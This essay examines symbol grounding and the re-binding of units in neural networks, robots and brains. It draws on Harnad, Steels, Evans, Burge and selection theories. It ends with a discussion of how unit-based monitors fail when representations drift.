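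At first, unit 1 responds to fire, unit 2 to water and unit 3 to cliff edges, and each unit produces the right word. A *permutation matrix*, P, reorders the units, and its inverse, P⁻¹, puts them back. Here P exchanges units 1 and 2. If the sensing matrix becomes PS and the naming matrix becomes WP⁻¹, then

(W P⁻¹)(P S) = W S

because P⁻¹ cancels P. The names stay the same although two of the three units have changed category.

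| Scene | Active unit before | Active unit after | Word if naming changes too | Word if only sensing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 | 2 | "fire" | "water" |
| Water | 2 | 1 | "water" | "fire" |
| Cliff edge | 3 | 3 | "cliff" | "cliff" |

If only the sensing matrix changes, two thirds of the names are wrong. The equation holds for any number of units, so a network could reshuffle a million units without misnaming anything, as long as the naming changed to match.

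By contrast, if a matrix Q replaces "fire" with "feu", the output becomes QWS and the sensing matrix stays the same. Whether "feu" is correct depends on the listener.

### What a recording of one unit would show

To someone who records only unit 1, the exchange looks like a large loss of information about fire. Suppose the system spends equal time in each arrangement, and the naming always matches the sensing. Before checking any unit, an observer has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether a scene contains a fire. In the first period, unit 1 removes all of it. In the second, unit 1 provides 0.92 bits about water, its new category, but only 0.25 bits about fire, because it rules out a fire when active but leaves a fire and a cliff edge equally likely when inactive.

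If the researcher pools the two periods, half the scenes in which unit 1 is active contain a fire, and so do a quarter of the scenes in which it is inactive. The remaining uncertainty about fire is

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 0.81) = 0.87 bits

so unit 1 appears to provide only 0.04 bits about fire. This is less than it provides in either period, because its activity is evidence for a fire in one and against a fire in the other. The system's *word* "fire" provides the full 0.92 bits throughout.

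By Armstrong's criterion, unit 1 is hardly a symbol for fire in a set of environments that includes both periods. This is a good reason not to give the unit one permanent label, but it isn't evidence that the system ever lost track of fire. A researcher who recorded the date along with the activity would get about 0.58 bits of information about fire from unit 1 on average, and could find the rest in unit 2.

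When drift is gradual, readouts have more time to adjust and don't have to keep up exactly, but something has to keep correcting them. Suppose the direction that represents fire turns by 1° a day, roughly the speed at which the codes for smells drifted in mice. A readout that still points where the direction pointed *d* days ago receives a fraction cos(*d*°) of the signal. A readout that lags by ten days therefore receives 98% of it, while one that never adjusts receives half after 60 days and nothing after 90.

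### Harnad on uniqueness

In 1993, the cognitive scientists Christiansen and Chater took the grounding problem to be that an outsider could always give a system's symbols a different interpretation. If they were right, a unit that had to be reinterpreted each month would clearly be ungrounded. Harnad replied that the goal of grounding "is not to guarantee uniqueness". Even if a set of symbols provably had only one possible interpretation, that interpretation would still come from people. Grounding requires a connection between symbols and what they stand for that doesn't depend on people. Harnad's example is a robot that keeps picking out cats when it uses its symbol for cats, whether or not anyone else interprets the symbol that way.

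Harnad was discussing a symbol that has several readings at once, whereas here one reading changes over time, so his reply doesn't settle the matter by itself. But his test applies to both cases. The three-unit system picks out fires before and after the exchange without needing anyone to interpret its units.

His mushroom forager is a case where a binding *ought* to change. Suppose the poisonous mushrooms in the old territory had red caps, and the forager has a unit for red caps whose readout leads the forager to avoid the mushroom. In the new territory, the red mushrooms are the good ones. Hunger, and the sight of a friend thriving on a mushroom the forager had refused, would force the binding to change. An observer who had labelled the unit "poisonous" would then be wrong, but a forager who kept the old binding would have lost track of which mushrooms are poisonous.

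In the same reply, Harnad says grounding belongs to the system as a whole, or at least to large interacting parts of it. So if the forager still avoids poison, it doesn't matter much to Harnad which unit helped.

### A robot and some rubbish bins

Robot engineers face a version of this problem whenever a robot's view changes. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, gave the name *anchoring* to creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the sensor data from the same physical object. They divided anchoring into finding an object, reacquiring it and tracking it. Their examples were an unmanned aircraft that watched traffic and a robot that moved around an office.

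Anchoring concerns particular objects, such as one cup, rather than general categories, such as cups or blue things. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe an anchor as a record that depends on the time *t*:

anchor(*t*) = (symbol, percept, signature)

The *percept* is a collection of measurements that the robot attributes to one object. The *signature* is the robot's best current estimate of the object's properties.

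One example is a robot that patrols corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. It sees two rubbish bins, creates anchors called Gar-1 and Gar-2, and goes up to each bin to record its smell. As the robot moves on, its vision system produces a new percept, Gar-27, for the first bin. The tracking procedure attaches this percept to Gar-1, so the robot keeps the smell it recorded earlier. Someone then adds a third bin and later removes it. While the robot fails to see this bin where it expects one, it lowers the "life" value of the bin's anchor, and it eventually deletes the anchor.

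A robot's symbol for a bin continues to refer to the same bin because the robot keeps updating the symbol's link to its sensor data. If the symbol stayed tied to the original percept, the robot would lose track of the bin at the first corner. So for individual objects, re-binding is part of how a machine stays connected to them.

The example doesn't show that the robot has meanings of its own, because its designers trained the vision system to detect rubbish bins and supplied the relation between words like "green" and the camera's measurements. But the robot can at least be wrong about which bin is which. In one of the examples, two bins look alike and only one has a recorded smell of ethanol. If someone swapped them unobserved, the robot might attribute the smell to the wrong bin, and it could discover the mistake by sniffing again.

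### Robots that invent names for colours

The robotics researcher Luc Steels wanted machines to do more of their own symbol grounding. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey commands about pyramids and rooms only because its programmers had worked out what counted as a pyramid. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, argues that training a robot on labelled examples doesn't solve the problem either, because people still choose the examples and supply the words.

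Steels therefore had robots play a guessing game with coloured samples on a table. The robots started with no colour categories and no words. One robot, the speaker, picks a sample and looks for a category that fits it and none of the other samples. If it has no such category, it creates one. It then says its word for the category, inventing one such as "wabado" if necessary. The hearer guesses which sample the word applies to and points at it. If the guess is right, both robots raise the score of the link between that word and that category and lower the scores of competing links. If it is wrong, they lower the score of the link they used. They also adjust scores for the categories themselves.

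This led a population of 20 agents, which took turns using the same robot bodies, to a shared vocabulary and almost complete success in the game. The agents' colour categories also became more alike, though never identical. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without naming them, ended up with categories that varied much more.

Any link between a word and a category could change after any game. "Wabado" might start out meaning one shade of blue and end up meaning another. The agents established the words' connection to colours through these changes, so the changes didn't undermine it. Steels thinks people do the same. If someone asks for the wine and gets a bottle of vinegar, both people learn to tell the bottles apart more carefully.

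Not everyone accepts that such games solve the grounding problem. Three years before the chapter appeared, Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* reviewed eight proposed solutions and rejected them all. It requires *zero semantical commitment*, which means designers may give a machine sensors, memory and algorithms, but no meanings, whether built in at the start or supplied later by someone who already has them. One of the eight was a related guessing game by Paul Vogt. Taddeo and Floridi objected that it assumes the players' symbols are already grounded and shows only how the players come to share them. They wrote that adding more people who have nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary doesn't help anyone learn Chinese.

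The dictionary comparison doesn't fit the colour game very well, because a player can point at a sample, which a reader confined to a dictionary can't do. Another objection from the same review fits better. Taddeo and Floridi criticise a different system because its programmers set the tasks, rewards and punishments, and Steels's team likewise decided what counted as winning.

Müller argues that nothing could satisfy Floridi and Taddeo's condition, including the solution they went on to propose. People might fail it as well, since nobody learns from scratch that hunger is bad. In any case, the condition concerns where meanings come from. A machine whose units never changed category would fail it just as easily, so the condition gives no special reason to object to re-binding.

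### When re-binding adds nothing

The forager, the corridor robot and the colour game all involve contact with things, but re-binding can also happen without it. Suppose a user tells a text-trained model that "fire" will be a code word for a delivery of flowers. The model's activity at the word "fire" may change a great deal, and the model may use the code perfectly. Even so, "fire" has only taken over the role of some other words. The code can give "fire" any connection to flowers that the model already had, but it doesn't create one if the model had none.

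This objection needs a limit, because new words can sometimes bring new information about the world. Suppose a chemist finds that a new refrigerant catches fire easily and publishes the result. A model that trains on the article may develop a danger unit that responds to mentions of the refrigerant. The change came only through text, but the refrigerant's behaviour caused that text. Coelho Mollo and Millière could count this indirect link towards grounding, though Harnad would want some direct experience first. Both could agree that a mere change of vocabulary passes on any existing connection to the world without adding to it.

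A more serious worry is that re-binding could excuse any mistake. When a fire unit responds to a sunset, that is normally an error, but a defender could say the unit has re-bound to "fire or sunset". When it then fails to respond to a candle, they could say it has re-bound to "large fire or sunset". If each response sets the binding, the unit can never be wrong, and Dretske's disjunction problem returns with a disjunction that changes over time.

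Avoiding this requires a way to distinguish re-binding from error that doesn't depend on the unit's latest response. A household smoke alarm illustrates one. Suppose corrosion makes its sensor respond to steam, so that it goes off whenever someone showers. It now predicts showers very well, but the residents would rightly say that it was broken. Now suppose they disconnect the siren, wire the sensor to the bathroom fan, and keep it for years because it clears the steam. They could then reasonably say that they have a steam detector. The sensor responds to the same things in both cases, but the cases differ in what uses the signal and why the sensor is still there. These differences are close to the two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for reference.

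The drifting cells in the maze experiment plausibly meet this standard. The mice needed that part of the brain to do the task, and they got no reward after a wrong turn. The direction for true answers that reversed in the conversation about chakras is a much worse candidate. Nothing in the conversation rewarded the model for being right about chakras, and its answers about them got worse.

### How "Madagascar" moved to an island

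In the cases so far, it is fairly clear whether a change is an error. But a name can shift from one thing to another so gradually that nobody could say when the new use stopped being a mistake. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the standard example in 1973. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors had told him, and the name came to refer to the large island off the coast.

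The example was a problem for a theory associated with Saul Kripke. The theory holds that a name refers to whatever it originally named, as long as each new speaker intends to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Polo presumably intended that, so this seems to imply that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the mainland.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information that speakers associate with it. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of teaching notes on his paper, retells his story about a young man called Turnip who leaves his town. Fifty years later, a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the town's oldest residents mistake him for Turnip. Younger people pick up the name from them, and then the old residents die. If the young people have learned almost nothing about the original Turnip, the name now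 refers to the hermit. If the old residents passed on plenty of stories about the original, it may still refer to him, and the young people would admit their mistake if they learned the facts.

Evans's idea gives sensible results for units in simple cases. If a fire unit responds to one sunset, the response is an error, because fires are still the dominant source of the unit's activity. But if the unit responds only to sirens for years, and everything that uses its output has adapted, it has become a siren unit.

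Intermediate cases are harder. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, stresses that a name is grounded in its bearer many times, whenever people encounter the bearer after first naming it. According to Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, Devitt thinks that encounters with something else weaken the old reference until it is replaced. Michaelson objects that this amounts to a vote with unknown rules. Suppose a unit has been active for 1,000 fires and then starts responding only to sirens, 100 times a day. When it becomes a siren unit depends on the rule, and nothing about the unit determines which rule to use. By a simple majority, it becomes one after ten days. If each old response counts for only a quarter as much as a new one, it does so on the third day.

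Michaelson proposes instead that later events can settle which practice an earlier use of a name belonged to. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" became the first instance of scat only because others took up the style. In a slightly fictionalised version of the history, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias sights what is now Madagascar in about 1500, finds an island called Madagascar on his map, and uses that name. Whether he has made a mistake or started a new practice depends on what people do afterwards. Michaelson prefers to say that Dias's first use belongs to both the old practice and the new one. In fact, Dias's crew called the island Saint Lawrence, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the name's use in the 16th century rather than the 17th.

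If Michaelson is right, a unit's first response to water might be either a mistake or the beginning of a water unit, and no one could tell which from recordings made that day. This is a plausible way to describe the unit afterwards, but it doesn't help people who rely on the unit in the meantime, such as those whose fire alarm fails because its unit is coming to stand for something else.

### A change of planet

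In Evans's example, people's use of the name changed. The philosopher Tyler Burge discussed a case in which the surroundings change and the person doesn't notice. In this extension of Putnam's Twin Earth story, someone secretly moves a man called Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth, a planet with XYZ in place of H₂O. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching* summarises the usual reaction, which is that his word "water" still means H₂O just after the move but comes to mean XYZ over time.

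This differs from all five ways a label can stop fitting. The liquid in the glasses changes, but Oscar's brain can respond to each glass exactly as it would have at home, and nobody has relabelled anything. A network with a camera could make the same journey, and an engineer couldn't detect the move from the network's numbers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether Oscar keeps his old concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* contrasts the view that a new concept replaces the old one with the view that Oscar gains a second concept and keeps the first, even if he can't tell them apart. When someone remembers swimming in a lake on Earth, he might still be thinking of H₂O. Similarly, a unit could help store facts about old fires while responding to something else in new scenes, and it would then be a mistake to ask which single category it stands for.

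Time alone can't change what a unit refers to. Suppose a factory refills its drinking tank with a poisonous liquid that looks like water, and the camera's water unit stays active. However many months pass, nobody would say that the unit's activity had become a correct response to the new liquid. XYZ is a better candidate for a new reference because, unlike the poison, it quenches Oscar's thirst as H₂O did.

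### How long selection takes

Selection-based theories have an advantage here because they specify what kind of event gives a unit new content. A unit comes to stand for sirens when training or evolution keeps it because it carries information about sirens. Until then, when the unit responds to sirens, it is failing to perform its old function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a short period of further training could begin to ground Swamp LLM, the accidental copy of a trained model, but they don't say how much selection is enough. One training step that happened to strengthen a unit's siren response would be a very weak basis for a new function, while a thousand steps that kept the response because it helped would be a good one. The theory doesn't set a threshold between the two, and perhaps it shouldn't, because there may be a period in which the unit has no definite content.

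If selection determines what units stand for, a network whose weights no longer change keeps the content it had when training ended, because nothing is selecting its units any more. If someone moved the network to Twin Earth, its water unit would go on standing for H₂O indefinitely, whereas what Oscar means by "water" could change because he keeps learning. The people who run the network might still select it in a looser sense, for instance by replacing it if it stopped being useful. Whether that counts depends on how broadly one defines selection.

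Drifting brain cells create the opposite difficulty. If a cell changed its preference every ten days and a new function took 30 days to establish, the cell would never keep a preference long enough to acquire the matching content. If every cell in the region behaved like this, none would stand for its current category, even though the animal turned the right way throughout. A defender of the theory could say that new functions form much faster. It seems more natural to assign the content to the larger group of cells together with its readouts, which have kept the same function throughout. That answer fits Harnad's view that grounding belongs to large parts of a system, and it makes re-binding by individual units much less of a threat.

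### The monitor outside the system

None of this helps an outside monitor unless someone updates the monitor. In the three-unit system, suppose a monitor raises a fire alarm whenever unit 1 is active. After units 1 and 2 exchange categories, it misses every fire and goes off for every water scene. It is right only about the cliff edges, a third of the scenes, whereas an alarm that never went off would be right about two thirds. The system itself still names everything correctly, but proof that it is grounded would give an engineer no reason to trust the monitor.

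The engineer could read the system's words instead of its units, since the words stayed correct. This works only if the system reports what it detects, and engineers usually monitor units because they suspect it might not. The engineer could also treat labels the way the corridor robot treats anchors. Each label would carry a date and a version of the network. The label would lose "life" whenever the unit failed to respond to a known fire, and if it kept failing, the engineer would delete it or search for a replacement. A single fire would reveal the exchange in the noise-free example, but real units would need many more.

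### Finding "danger" from inside the brain

Brains may contain a similar monitor. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post last revised in March 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including those behind innate drives.

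The fixed circuits have to work with the learned model, but genes can't specify in advance which of the model's cells will represent what, so the circuits receive its activity without labels. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and says that evolution had to solve it. He focuses mainly on social instincts such as compassion and spite, but fear raises the same problem. A drive to avoid danger has to respond to more than the few threats that were common during our evolution. For example, it has to respond to a polite email asking for a password, and genes can't specify which cells will represent such an email.

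A fixed circuit could start from signals that mean roughly the same thing in every generation, such as pain or a shape that suddenly looms. When one of these occurs, the brain could strengthen the link from whatever is active in the learned model to the fear response. After enough occasions, activity in the model could produce fear before any pain arrived. Pain would train this link as an engineer's labelled scenes train a probe. This process would also allow for drift, because each new occasion would train the link on the cells active at the time.

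Pain can't be the only signal that keeps the link up to date. Few people learn about cliffs by falling off them, and the mice in the smell experiment went on avoiding the smell without further shocks. In such cases some other signal would have to update the link, perhaps one of those that Schoonover and colleagues suggested, or another animal's alarm. Byrnes presents his sketches of social instincts as illustrations of the kind of algorithm to look for, not as complete descriptions of how the brain does it.

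An artificial network could use the same arrangement, with a small, fixed set of trusted signals that keeps retraining a danger readout as the units change. The readout would be only as good as those signals. If they covered burns and falls but not fraud, the readout could keep up with every change in how the network represents fire and still fail to flag a fraudulent email.
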